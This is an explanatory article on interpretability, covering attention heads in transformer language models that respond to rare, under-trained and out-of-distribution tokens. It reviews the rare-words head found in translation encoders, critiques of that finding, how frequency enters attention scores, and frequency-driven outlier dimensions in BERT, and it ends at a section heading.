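# Attention heads that respond to rare, unfamiliar and out-of-distribution tokens in transformer language models

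## Attention heads, token frequency and three meanings of sensitivity to rare tokens

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each position in a text, the head determines which other positions to draw information from. A transformer contains from a few dozen to several thousand heads, and some follow recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous word or linking a verb to its subject. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) also describes a head in translation models that tends to point to the least frequent words in a sentence. It is less clear whether text-generating models contain such a head, or whether heads behave differently on misspellings, unknown names and vocabulary entries that hardly appeared in training. The findings are also easy to misread, because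 "rare" can refer to at least four properties and "responds to" can refer to at least three measurements.

### Tokens and vocabularies

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Most current models use a vocabulary built with byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression. The procedure starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain split into several. In a toy example from the paper, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yield the symbols "low" and "er",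 so the tokenizer can represent the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, list vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2, 50,257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. The same word can therefore be one token in one model and three in another, and a rare word may contain no rare tokens.

### What one head computes

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The heads and the network add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

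*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The original model had two stacks of six layers, an encoder and a decoder, with eight self-attention heads per layer. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each of its positions can attend to every other. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, and a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. Most current text-generating models, including GPT and Llama, keep only the decoder.

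A head begins by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query serves when the position attends, the key serves when another position attends to it, and the value holds the content that the other position copies. To work out how much position i attends to position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of d, the length of the key vector. The softmax function then makes the scores of all available positions positive and scales them to sum to 1:

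a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The number a(i, j) is the attention weight. The head's output at position i is the sum of all available values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at that position.

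Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The original transformer used d = 64, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where its gradient is close to zero.

Even scaled scores can produce very different weights. If one of three positions scores 2 and the other two score 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights for one query always sum to 1, so a token can gain attention just because other tokens score low. A token with a large weight may still contribute little information, because its value vector may be close to zero.

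### How uneven token frequencies are

Token frequency is the number of times a token occurs in the training text, whatever its context. Token frequencies are extremely skewed. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word occurs about one ten-thousandth as often as the most common one. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that repeated byte pair merges bring token frequencies closer to Zipf's law, and *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports roughly the same distribution for three kinds of tokenizer. The law fits worst for the most common and the rarest words. Many of the rarest words appear only once in a dataset, so chance distorts their counts, which makes frequency harder to measure for the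 words that research on rarity studies.

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words made up 74.4% of one large web corpus and 75.5% of another. Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries made word frequencies more skewed. With the larger vocabulary, the average prediction loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from about 11.2 to 13.4 nats (units of surprisal based on the natural logarithm), even though the model's overall loss fell.

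According to *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), the more frequent a token is, the faster a model learns it. The paper also found that weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks a model's parameters, harms low-frequency tokens most. A head could therefore treat rare tokens differently either because it detects rarity or because the model has learned their vectors less well.

### Rare, surprising, under-trained and out-of-distribution

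A token's frequency describes how common it is overall, while its surprisal depends on the context of each occurrence, so a rare word can be less surprising than a common one. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token in its context. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, calculated both quantities for the sentence "The soup was seasoned with coriander". To make them comparable, they expressed frequency on the same logarithmic scale, as "unigram surprisal", which ignores context. "Coriander" is the rarest word in the sentence, with a unigram surprisal of 20.10 based on a standard word-frequency database, but its surprisal in context is only 8.58 because the reader expects a seasoning there. "The" is the most common word, with a unigram surprisal of 4.22, but as the opening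 word it has a surprisal in context of 21.75, the highest in the sentence.

Even the frequency estimate depends on its source. When Hopton and colleagues estimated frequency from the language model's own distribution, the gap between "coriander" and "salt" rose from 5.48 to 11.89.

Surprisal and rarity are only loosely correlated across words. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared them for 15,155 metaphorically used words in Pythia, a family of decoder models in eight sizes. The rank correlation was between 0.40 and 0.61, and it was lower in larger models. After only 128 training steps, it reached 0.95 in the smallest model. At that stage, a head that tracked surprisal would look almost identical to one that tracked frequency. The two would be much easier to distinguish in a large, fully trained model.

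An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that was hardly ever or never used in training. Its cause is different from that of ordinary low frequency. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, often on different text, and some entries then go unused. Byte pair encoding also leaves unused entries when it merges every occurrence of a symbol into a longer one. Sennrich and colleagues noted the symbol "safeguar", which had always merged into "safeguard" in their training text.

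The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested suspicious tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models use the same tokenizer, so whether a token is under-trained depends on the model.

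When such a token causes odd behaviour, researchers call it a glitch token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered properly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they deleted a space from the question, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model answered about curry dishes. The name was equally obscure in both versions, and only its tokenization differed.

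Out-of-distribution means unlike the training text, and it can apply to a whole input that contains no rare token. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple synthetic stories without typos, using single characters as tokens, and then gave it stories with misspelt words. The misspellings consisted of ordinary characters in sequences that were essentially absent from the training text. They chose this setting because it is hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a model trained on a large share of the internet. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also describes "out-of-distribution" as less clearly defined for language than for other kinds of data.

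High surprisal is also not the same as being out-of-distribution. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that language models assign significantly higher probability to repetitive text, so an out-of-distribution input can have low surprisal if it is repetitive. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of shift, neither of which requires unusual words. The first is a shift in background, such as from film reviews to book reviews, and the second is a shift in meaning, such as when a system that books flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

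### Rare token as key, as query and as target

Suppose a decoder reads "seasoned with coriander and salt", with one token per word, and one of its heads gives the key of "coriander" a score of 2 and every other key a score of 0, whatever the query. The rounded attention weights are below, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to.

| | seasoned | with | coriander | and | salt |
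|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seasoned** | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| **with** | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| **coriander** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | – | – |
| **and** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | – |
| **salt** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The "coriander" column shows attention to the rare token as key, and the "coriander" row shows attention from it as query. The third measurement treats the rare token as the target, which the model is still predicting. A decoder predicts each token from the position before it, so this measurement uses the "with" row.

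This head is clearly sensitive to rare tokens as keys but not as queries. The "coriander" row follows the same rule as the rows below it, and its large entry comes from the token attending to its own key. When the model is predicting "coriander", the head splits its attention evenly, because the token is not yet in the input and has no key to attend to.

Conversely, because separate learned matrices produce queries and keys, a head's queries could make it attend to the previous token only when the current token is rare. The "coriander" row would then put most of its weight on "with", but the "coriander" column would look unremarkable, so a study that measured only columns would miss this head.

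Given the same preceding text, a decoder's attention weights in the "with" row are identical whether the target is "coriander" or "salt", because the mask keeps the next word out of the computation. If a study finds that attention differs before rare and common targets, the difference must come from the contexts in which rare words tend to appear. The head's output can still matter more for one target than for the other, because the same output may raise the probability of "salt" and lower that of "coriander". Attention weights alone do not reveal this effect on predictions.

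A translation encoder does not predict the next token, so only the key and query measurements apply to it, and a rare word at the end of the sentence can receive attention from every position. In a decoder, the last word receives attention only from itself and the first word receives it from every position, so raw attention totals mix the effects of frequency and position. In both types of model, attention to a position is less clearly attention to its word in later layers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "coriander" already contains information from other positions, and a later head may be responding to that information.

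### Sinks, positional heads, induction heads and ablation

Several well-known attention patterns can give rare tokens high weight for reasons unrelated to rarity. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention although heads take little information from it. If the first token is a rare name, its high weight is not evidence that heads respond to rare names. A positional head attends to a fixed relative position. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was the token just before or just after the current one. Such a head will attend to a rare token whenever one is in that position.

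An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. If a text mentions "Mira Kovacs" and later reaches "Mira" again, an induction head at the second "Mira" attends to "Kovacs". The surname may be rare, but the head attends to it because "Mira" was repeated. Controlled comparisons can distinguish this effect of repetition from a response to token frequency.

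Ablation tests whether a model's predictions depend on a head. Researchers switch off the head or replace its output, then measure how the predictions change. Comparing the change on rare and common targets is the natural way to test for sensitivity in the target sense. However, how the heads are removed affects what the result means. Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close completely, and found that an English–Russian model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads with a drop of only 0.15 points in BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. They kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining parts could compensate. Their result therefore shows how many heads the model can learn to do without. Switching off the same heads in the finished model, with no further training, could reduce translation quality considerably more.

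## The head that points to the rarest word in translation models

The idea of a head for rare words comes from machine translation. Voita and colleagues studied which encoder heads a translation model relies on and what those heads do. They trained standard transformers, with six encoder layers of eight heads each, to translate English into Russian, German and French. For each language pair they used 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that publishes shared training data. They also trained an English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. All the models used byte pair encoding with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the "rare words" in the study are really rare tokens, some of which are only pieces of words.

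The researchers first ranked the heads by importance, then examined the attention patterns of some of them, mostly those near the top. They found the rare-words pattern while inspecting a highly ranked head. They did not test all 48 encoder heads for sensitivity to word frequency, so the study leaves open whether other heads have a weaker version of the pattern.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

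Voita and colleagues ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers and later adapted to translation. The method starts from one output of the network and works backwards, dividing that output among the neurons that produced it. In this study, the output was the score, before the softmax, of the model's top-ranked next token in the translation.

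The division follows a simple rule. Most neurons compute a weighted sum of the neurons before them. If neuron v is such a sum, the share of v that belongs to an earlier neuron u is u's term divided by the whole sum:

share(u → v) = W(u, v) · u / Σ W(u′, v) · u′

Here W(u, v) is the learned weight between the two neurons, and the sum runs over all neurons u′ that feed into v. An earlier neuron usually feeds into several later ones, so its relevance is the total of what it receives from each:

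relevance(u) = Σ share(u → z) · relevance(z)

Suppose the output score is 10, and neurons A and B contribute 6 and 4 to it. Head 1 supplied half of A's value and a quarter of B's, and head 2 supplied the rest. Head 1 then receives 3 + 1 = 4 units of relevance, and head 2 receives 3 + 3 = 6. The total is still 10 because the rule passes relevance backwards without creating or losing any.

Voita and colleagues stopped the calculation at the encoder layer they were studying. They summed the relevance of the neurons in each head's output, divided this by the total for all heads in that layer, and averaged the result over every step of generating translations for a development set (text held back from training).

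This ranks heads only within each layer. A head with high relevance in the first layer matters more than the other seven heads there, but its score cannot be compared with those of heads in the fifth layer. The calculation also ignores the network's non-linear activation functions, and its results are harder to interpret when contributions have opposite signs. For example, contributions of 5 and −3 add up to 2, which gives shares of 2.5 and −1.5.

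More importantly for a study of rarity, the average covers all the words of the translation, so it does not distinguish a head that helps with rare target words from one that helps equally with all of them. The study found that the rare-words head attends to rare tokens as keys, but it did not measure rare tokens as targets.

### How often the head finds the rarest token

In all four models, one head in the first layer had much higher relevance than the others in that layer. The researchers found that this head pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence, meaning that it gave them its largest attention weight. The table compares their figures with the rate for a head that picks a token uniformly at random.

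| Training data | Where the head points | Reported rate | Uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | The rarest token | 66% | 12.5% |
| OpenSubtitles | One of the two rarest | 83% | 25% |
| WMT | One of the two rarest | More than 50% | 8.3% |

The reported rates cover only sentences whose rarest token lies outside the 500 most frequent tokens. This filter removes sentences made up entirely of very common tokens, such as "I don't know what you want", where it would mean little to call one token the rarest. It may remove many sentences from subtitles, but the paper does not give the number that remain. The filter also keeps sentences whose rarest token is fairly ordinary, since the 501st most common token in a vocabulary of 32,000 is not rare by most standards. The finding therefore concerns how tokens rank by frequency within a sentence, and does not show that the head responds once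 a token falls below some fixed frequency.

The chance column is a rough calculation from the average sentence lengths in the paper, 8 tokens for OpenSubtitles and 24 for WMT. One of 8 tokens is 12.5% and two of 24 are 8.3%. By this estimate, the WMT result is at least six times chance, although it looks weaker than the OpenSubtitles results, which are about five and three times chance. A longer sentence has more wrong tokens to choose from.

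These figures are approximate, partly because the average chance cannot be calculated from the average length alone. If half of the sentences had 4 tokens and half had 12, the mean length would still be 8, but a random choice would find the rarest token 16.7% of the time. The filter lowers the chance, because longer sentences are more likely to contain an uncommon token and so stay in the sample. The paper also gives the two lengths in a passage about decoder heads, without specifying whether they refer to the English sentences or the translations. These uncertainties are unlikely to explain the difference between 12.5% and 66%.

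A more serious problem is that a head can easily beat uniform choice without responding to rarity. Nouns, names and main verbs are usually rarer than articles, pronouns and prepositions, so a head that preferred content words for any reason would often pick the rarest token. Suppose the three rarest tokens in an eight-token subtitle are its three content words. A head that picked one of those three at random would find the rarest token 33% of the time and one of the two rarest 67% of the time. The reported 66% and 83% are higher, but the second figure is 16 percentage points above this baseline, compared with 58 above uniform choice.

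### A looser standard than for other heads

Voita and colleagues used stricter criteria for the other two kinds of head. Positional heads had to meet the 90% threshold mentioned earlier. For syntactic heads, they parsed held-out sentences automatically and counted how often a head's largest weight connected two words in a given grammatical relation, such as verb and subject. They called a head syntactic only if it did at least 10% better than a baseline that always guessed the most frequent relative position for that relation.

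Two syntactic heads had similar accuracy, but only one clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the same relative position. In the OpenSubtitles model, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. In the WMT model, the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, but the baseline reached 72% because English adjectives usually come right before their nouns.

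The paper sets no threshold and reports no baseline for the rare-words head. The head would fail a 90% test even if either of the two rarest tokens counted as correct. A fair equivalent of the syntactic baseline would be to guess the rarest token from position or part of speech. Readers cannot calculate the positional version from the published figures, because the paper does not report how often the rarest token appears in a given position, such as near the end of the sentence. The paper also does not make clear whether a "case" in the percentages is a whole sentence or a single attending token.

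Voita and colleagues defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, averaged over the tokens of the development set. A head with a confidence of 0.8 typically puts 80% of its attention on one token, and every positional head exceeded that value. Heads with higher relevance generally had higher confidence across the encoder. The one clear exception was the rare-words head, which had low confidence even though it was the most relevant head in the first layer.

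A head can count as pointing to the rarest token even if most of its attention goes elsewhere. In an eight-token sentence, for example, it might give the rarest token a weight of 0.23 and each of the other seven 0.11. Given its low confidence, the head in the paper seems to have a moderate preference for infrequent tokens, spread over several positions. The paper notes the mismatch between the head's low confidence and its high relevance but does not explain it. The rare tokens may have large value vectors, so that even a modest weight on them has a large effect on the head's output.

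### What pruning adds

Relevance propagation divides a trained model's output among its parts without removing any of them. As a second test, Voita and colleagues pruned heads from the encoder using the gates described earlier. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the missing heads, and continued training the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates. A stronger penalty left fewer heads.

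After pruning left 17 of the 48 encoder heads in the English–Russian subtitle model, the remaining heads still performed every function the researchers had identified, including attention to rare words. The researchers took this as confirmation that these functions are the most important ones. The support is fairly weak for the rare-words head, because any particular head would have had a 35% chance (17 in 48) of surviving if the pruning had removed heads at random. The joint survival of all the functions is better evidence, but most of them are positional or syntactic. The paper's list of key findings also describes the important heads as attending to neighbouring words and to syntactic relations, without mentioning rare words.

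During continued training, as the number of heads fell, Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads, and positional heads started to track syntactic relations as well. A function can therefore survive the loss of the head that originally performed it. Its survival also doesn't show that translation would suffer without it, since the subtitle model lost only 0.25 BLEU when just four encoder heads were left.

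A more direct test would switch off only the rare-words head in the trained model, do the same to other first-layer heads, and compare the damage. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects, using the same intervention on other heads as a baseline. The 2019 study does not make this comparison for the rare-words head.

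### Rare tokens under three training objectives

Three members of the original team soon took a less favourable view of the head. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) compared three models that had the same architecture, training text and initial parameters but different training objectives. The first was a translation model, whose encoder they analysed. The second was a left-to-right language model, which predicts each token from the preceding ones. The third was a masked language model, trained like Google's BERT to recover 15% of the input tokens, most of them replaced by a mask symbol and some of the rest by random tokens. The researchers repeated the work with different amounts of English–German and English–French data, up to 38 million sentence pairs, and report that their findings held throughout.

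They measured how much each token influences the rest of its sentence. To measure a token's influence in one layer, they ran the sentence through the model twice, once normally and once with the other tokens prevented from attending to that token in that layer. They then compared the other tokens' vectors from the two runs using canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate as strongly as possible. If the vectors hardly changed, the token had little influence.

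Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder, where the earlier study had located the rare-words head, and in every layer of the left-to-right language model. But rare tokens were not the most influential in the lower layers of the masked model.

In the translation model and the left-to-right language model, frequent tokens also changed more from layer to layer than rare ones, although in the language model the difference faded towards the top layers. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a web article that accompanies the paper, offers the informal explanation that a rare token already carries a lot of information, so it passes on a lot and changes little, while a frequent token carries little and takes on more from its context.

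The experiment does not show that the left-to-right model has rare-words heads in all its layers, because barring attention to a token affects all eight heads in a layer at once. The resulting change could come from one head that strongly prefers rare tokens, or from eight heads that treat rare and common tokens alike but copy more distinctive content when they attend to a rare one. Only the translation study looked at which head was responsible.

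Voita, Sennrich and Titov attributed the exception to the noise in masked training. A masked model's input regularly has missing or wrong tokens, and they proposed that this teaches the model not to rely too much on individual tokens before processing their context. When they trained new translation and left-to-right models with each input token replaced by a random one 10% of the time, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They concluded that the rare-words head in the translation encoders was probably due to overfitting, and the web article calls it "a fancy kind of model overfitting".

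The experiment supports the first part of this explanation better than the second. Training with noisy input removed the extreme influence of rare tokens, so neither the architecture of a translation encoder nor its task makes that influence necessary. But overfitting normally means that a model has learned patterns that help on its training text and fail on new text. Showing this would require comparing how useful the head is on the two kinds of text, and the paper reports no such comparison. It also does not report whether the first-layer head disappeared from the models trained with noise.

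Another possible reading depends on how the random replacements were distributed. Under Zipf's law, the rarer half of a 32,000-token vocabulary makes up only about 6% of ordinary text. If the replacements were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, half of them would belong to that rarer half, and nearly half of the rare tokens in the input would be noise, compared with about 0.3% of the occurrences of the 500 most common tokens. Training on such text would favor giving rare tokens less influence, even if relying on them was sensible in clean text. The paper does not specify how the replacements were drawn, so the result is compatible with both readings.

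### Few replications, many citations

Researchers seem to have rarely repeated the original measurement, and published tests on BERT and its relatives appear to be scarce. A proper replication would count how often each head in another model puts its largest weight on the rarest token, then compare the result with a suitable baseline. Rare tokens had no special influence in the masked model, which gives some reason to doubt that BERT has a dominant rare-words head in its first layer. This evidence is indirect, because that model was trained much like BERT but built for the comparison. A head could also attend more to rare tokens without having much effect.

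Two other accounts of specialised heads do not list one that responds to rare words, but this is only weak evidence against such a head, because both describe patterns that researchers had noticed and neither tested heads for sensitivity to word frequency. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) examines translation models whose heads can give a token a weight of exactly zero. It describes positional heads, an "interrogation" head and a first-layer head that joins the pieces of split words. The last of these may be most active on rare words, because byte pair encoding splits those most, but it responds to the splitting rather than to rarity itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes positional, subword-joining, syntactic and duplicate-token heads as types with recognisable attention patterns.

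Wang, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Head Self-Attention with Role-Guided Masks*, forced certain heads to play roles that earlier studies had described. A head with the rare-words role could attend only to the 10% least frequent tokens of the text, or two tokens in a 20-token sentence. They tested the design on six text classification datasets, then turned the heads with special roles back into ordinary heads, one role at a time. Average accuracy fell each time, most of all without the role for major syntactic relations. A head restricted to rare tokens can therefore be useful to a classifier, but the experiment does not show whether models develop such a head without being forced to.

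Wang and colleagues credit their definition of the role to the 2019 translation study, but the 10% cut-off does not come from that study. The original claim was that the head tends to point to the least frequent tokens, and in one model it pointed to the single rarest token in 66% of cases. A head that can attend only to the least frequent tokens is a much stricter version of this. The second 2019 paper had already made the claim a little stronger when it described the earlier finding as a dedicated head that tends to point to the least frequent tokens "in every sentence" and left out the filter on the 500 most common tokens.

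By 2024, the head had appeared in the literature on large language models as a general type. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys only decoder-only models and explicitly excludes early work on BERT-type models. But it lists a "Rare Words Head", which "focuses on tokens that appear with the lowest frequency", in one sentence with one reference. The description closely resembles the result from translation encoders, which would fall outside the survey's scope.

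Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, present "Rare Words Heads" as an established example of specialisation inside large language models, and say that these heads help a model identify unique and meaningful details in a text. Their own experiments examined heads that attend to images in nine vision-language models, and did not test for attention to rare words. The claim that the heads help in this way does not come from the 2019 translation study either, which did not investigate how the model used the head's output.

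Findings from translation models may not hold for decoder models, and the reports on decoder models so far conflict. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found that one head's attention in a small decoder model has a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency, meaning that it attends more to rarer tokens. However, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) report that rare tokens have no dedicated attention routes.

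## How an attention score can come to depend on token frequency

The attention formula doesn't include how often a token occurred in training, so a head can respond to rarity only if the vectors that reach it differ between common and rare tokens and its learned matrices turn that difference into higher or lower scores. The algebra is simplest in the first layer of a model that adds a position vector to each token's vector, as GPT-2 and BERT do, because no earlier head has moved information between positions.

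### Splitting a first-layer score

Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i, meaning the vector that the model looks up for that vocabulary entry, and let pᵢ be the vector for the position itself. The first layer receives eᵢ + pᵢ. Multiplying the head's query matrix by its transposed key matrix gives a single matrix M, so the score before scaling is:

s(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) M (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢMeⱼᵀ + eᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMeⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

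The first product compares two tokens and might be large when "Jackson" attends to "Michael". The middle two each combine a token with a position. The last compares two positions, so it can make a head attend to the previous position whatever the tokens are.

None of the four terms depends on the key token alone. But GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every query. Multiplying this bias by the key matrix gives a fixed vector c, which adds two more terms to the score, c·eⱼ and c·pⱼ. The term c·eⱼ depends only on the token at position j, so it raises or lowers that token's score for every query. This is the most direct way for a head to respond to rare tokens as keys.

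A bias on the keys has no such effect, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. For the same reason, a term that depends only on the query token cannot change the attention weights.

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked out all six terms for the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. They included layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it reaches the heads and so divides every term by the standard deviation of the entries in the vectors involved. They measured each term's contribution by subtracting it from the scores and seeing how much the attention weights changed. The two terms that mix tokens and positions contributed less than the others, while c·eⱼ contributed strongly.

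Because of the normalization, even the position terms depend slightly on token frequency. Kamoda and colleagues found that the embeddings of rare tokens have a higher variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency was −0.63), so the normalization divides their position terms by a larger standard deviation and shrinks them more.

Some newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, have no biases in these layers. As Kamoda and colleagues point out, c·eⱼ then disappears, and their split into context-free and comparison terms no longer applies. A head in such a model could still favor certain keys regardless of the query if the token embeddings have something in common. If ē is the average embedding, the token–token term splits again:

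eᵢMeⱼᵀ = ēMeⱼᵀ + (eᵢ − ē)Meⱼᵀ

The first part is the same for every query, like c·eⱼ, so a head without a bias could still respond to rare keys.

### From log frequency to a power law

Let fⱼ be the frequency of token j as a share of all training tokens. If the key-only part of the score, after scaling, equals −a log fⱼ for some constant a, and the other terms are the same for all keys, the attention weight is proportional to:

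exp(−a log fⱼ) = fⱼ^(−a)

When a = 0.5, a token that is 100 times rarer than another receives 10 times as much attention. When a is negative, the more common token receives more. The table below shows how a head would divide its attention among four tokens, using frequencies and values of a invented for illustration.

| Token frequency | Weight if a = 0.5 | Weight if a = 0.1 | Weight if a = −0.5 |
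|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 12.0% | 90.1% |
| 0.0001 | 3.0% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.0002 | 2.1% | 20.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.0000001 | 94.8% | 44.7% | 0.1% |

For a = 0.5, the four values of fⱼ^(−a) are about 4.5, 100, 70.7 and 3,162. They sum to about 3,337, so the rarest token's share is 3,162/3,337, or about 95%.

If nothing else affects the scores, the rarest token gets the largest weight whenever a is positive, however small. The low confidence of the rare-words head in translation models would fit a small positive a with some interference from the other terms.

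The very rare token's 95% share of the attention also depends on there being only four tokens. In a 1,000-token text drawn from a 50,000-token vocabulary that follows Zipf's law, the average value of fⱼ^(−0.5) is about 132. The same token would receive only about 2% of the attention, still more than 20 times an equal share. For this reason, raw weights from short sentences and long documents are not comparable, even within one head.

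### Rotary encoding and later layers

Llama and many other current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position instead of adding a position vector to the token. The dot product of a query and a key therefore depends on the distance between their tokens. The first-layer score has no separate position–position term, and distance affects every part of it, including the part that would otherwise depend only on the key token.

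A preference for rare keys can survive this, but its strength may vary with distance. Different pairs of entries rotate at different speeds. In a common version of the method, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, so a preference stored there would keep reversing. The slowest pairs barely move over hundreds of tokens, so one stored there would stay nearly constant.

In later layers, the split produces many more terms. The input to the second layer of the smallest GPT-2 model is the sum of a token embedding, a position vector, the outputs of 12 heads and the output of a feed-forward network. These 15 parts give 225 products for each score, not counting biases. An earlier layer may also have strengthened or removed the frequency information. A correlation between attention and frequency in a late layer can still be real, but it is not enough to identify where the frequency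 information came from.

### Frequency information in token vectors

For the power law to hold even roughly, c·eⱼ would have to rise as frequency falls. Kamoda and colleagues compared c·eⱼ with token counts from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The rank correlation was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rarer tokens tended to have higher key-only scores. A rank correlation only compares orderings, so we cannot use these figures to estimate a or to establish that the relation is logarithmic.

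Information about token frequency must also remain after layer normalization, which made the lengths of GPT-2's token embeddings almost identical. The key-only scores still tracked frequency afterwards, so the direction of the vectors must encode some of this information.

On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, because its position terms strongly favor them. Its token–token term also helps join the pieces of split words. Head 7 is therefore not a rare-words head, and it shows that a preference for rare keys can be part of a head's scores without determining where most of its attention goes.

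Evidence from BERT-type encoders concerns "outlier dimensions", a few entries of the vectors for which the model has learned unusually large parameters in layer after layer. *BERT Busters* (2021) found them in six BERT-type models and in four other transformers, including GPT-2. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the main test on BERT by switching off two outlier dimensions, out of 768, in every layer. This set only 48 of about 110 million parameters to zero, but it lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 84.5% to 58.4%. Switching off two random dimensions had no visible effect.

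Puccetti and colleagues then ran Wikipedia text through BERT and compared the size of these entries with each token's frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions. For one outlier dimension, it was strong in the early layers and weakened later. For the other, it peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that BERT computes part of its frequency information as it processes the text, instead of only copying it from the embeddings.

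Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large values in these outlier dimensions also tended to receive more attention from the other tokens. In an example from the tenth layer, switching off the dimensions removed the vertical stripes in the attention maps, which appear when nearly every token attends to the same few keys. In BERT these keys are often punctuation marks or special symbols, such as the separator that marks the end of a passage. BERT seems to use frequency information to direct attention towards certain common tokens, which is the opposite of what a rare-words head does.

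To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered versions of the same text. The first model's text had a separator after every sentence, and switching off that model's worst outlier lowered its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. The third model's text also had many common tokens replaced with random rare ones, and switching off its worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. This suggests that uneven token frequencies contribute to the outliers. However, the researchers note that the third model was less accurate overall (76.8% compared with 79.6%), which may explain part of the smaller drop.

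The second model fits this account less well. It had about a tenth as many separators, but switching off its one harmful outlier lowered performance by 31.8 points. If the high frequency of separators were the main cause, the drop should have been smaller than in the first model. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one important outlier relies on it more.

### How training could favor distinctive tokens

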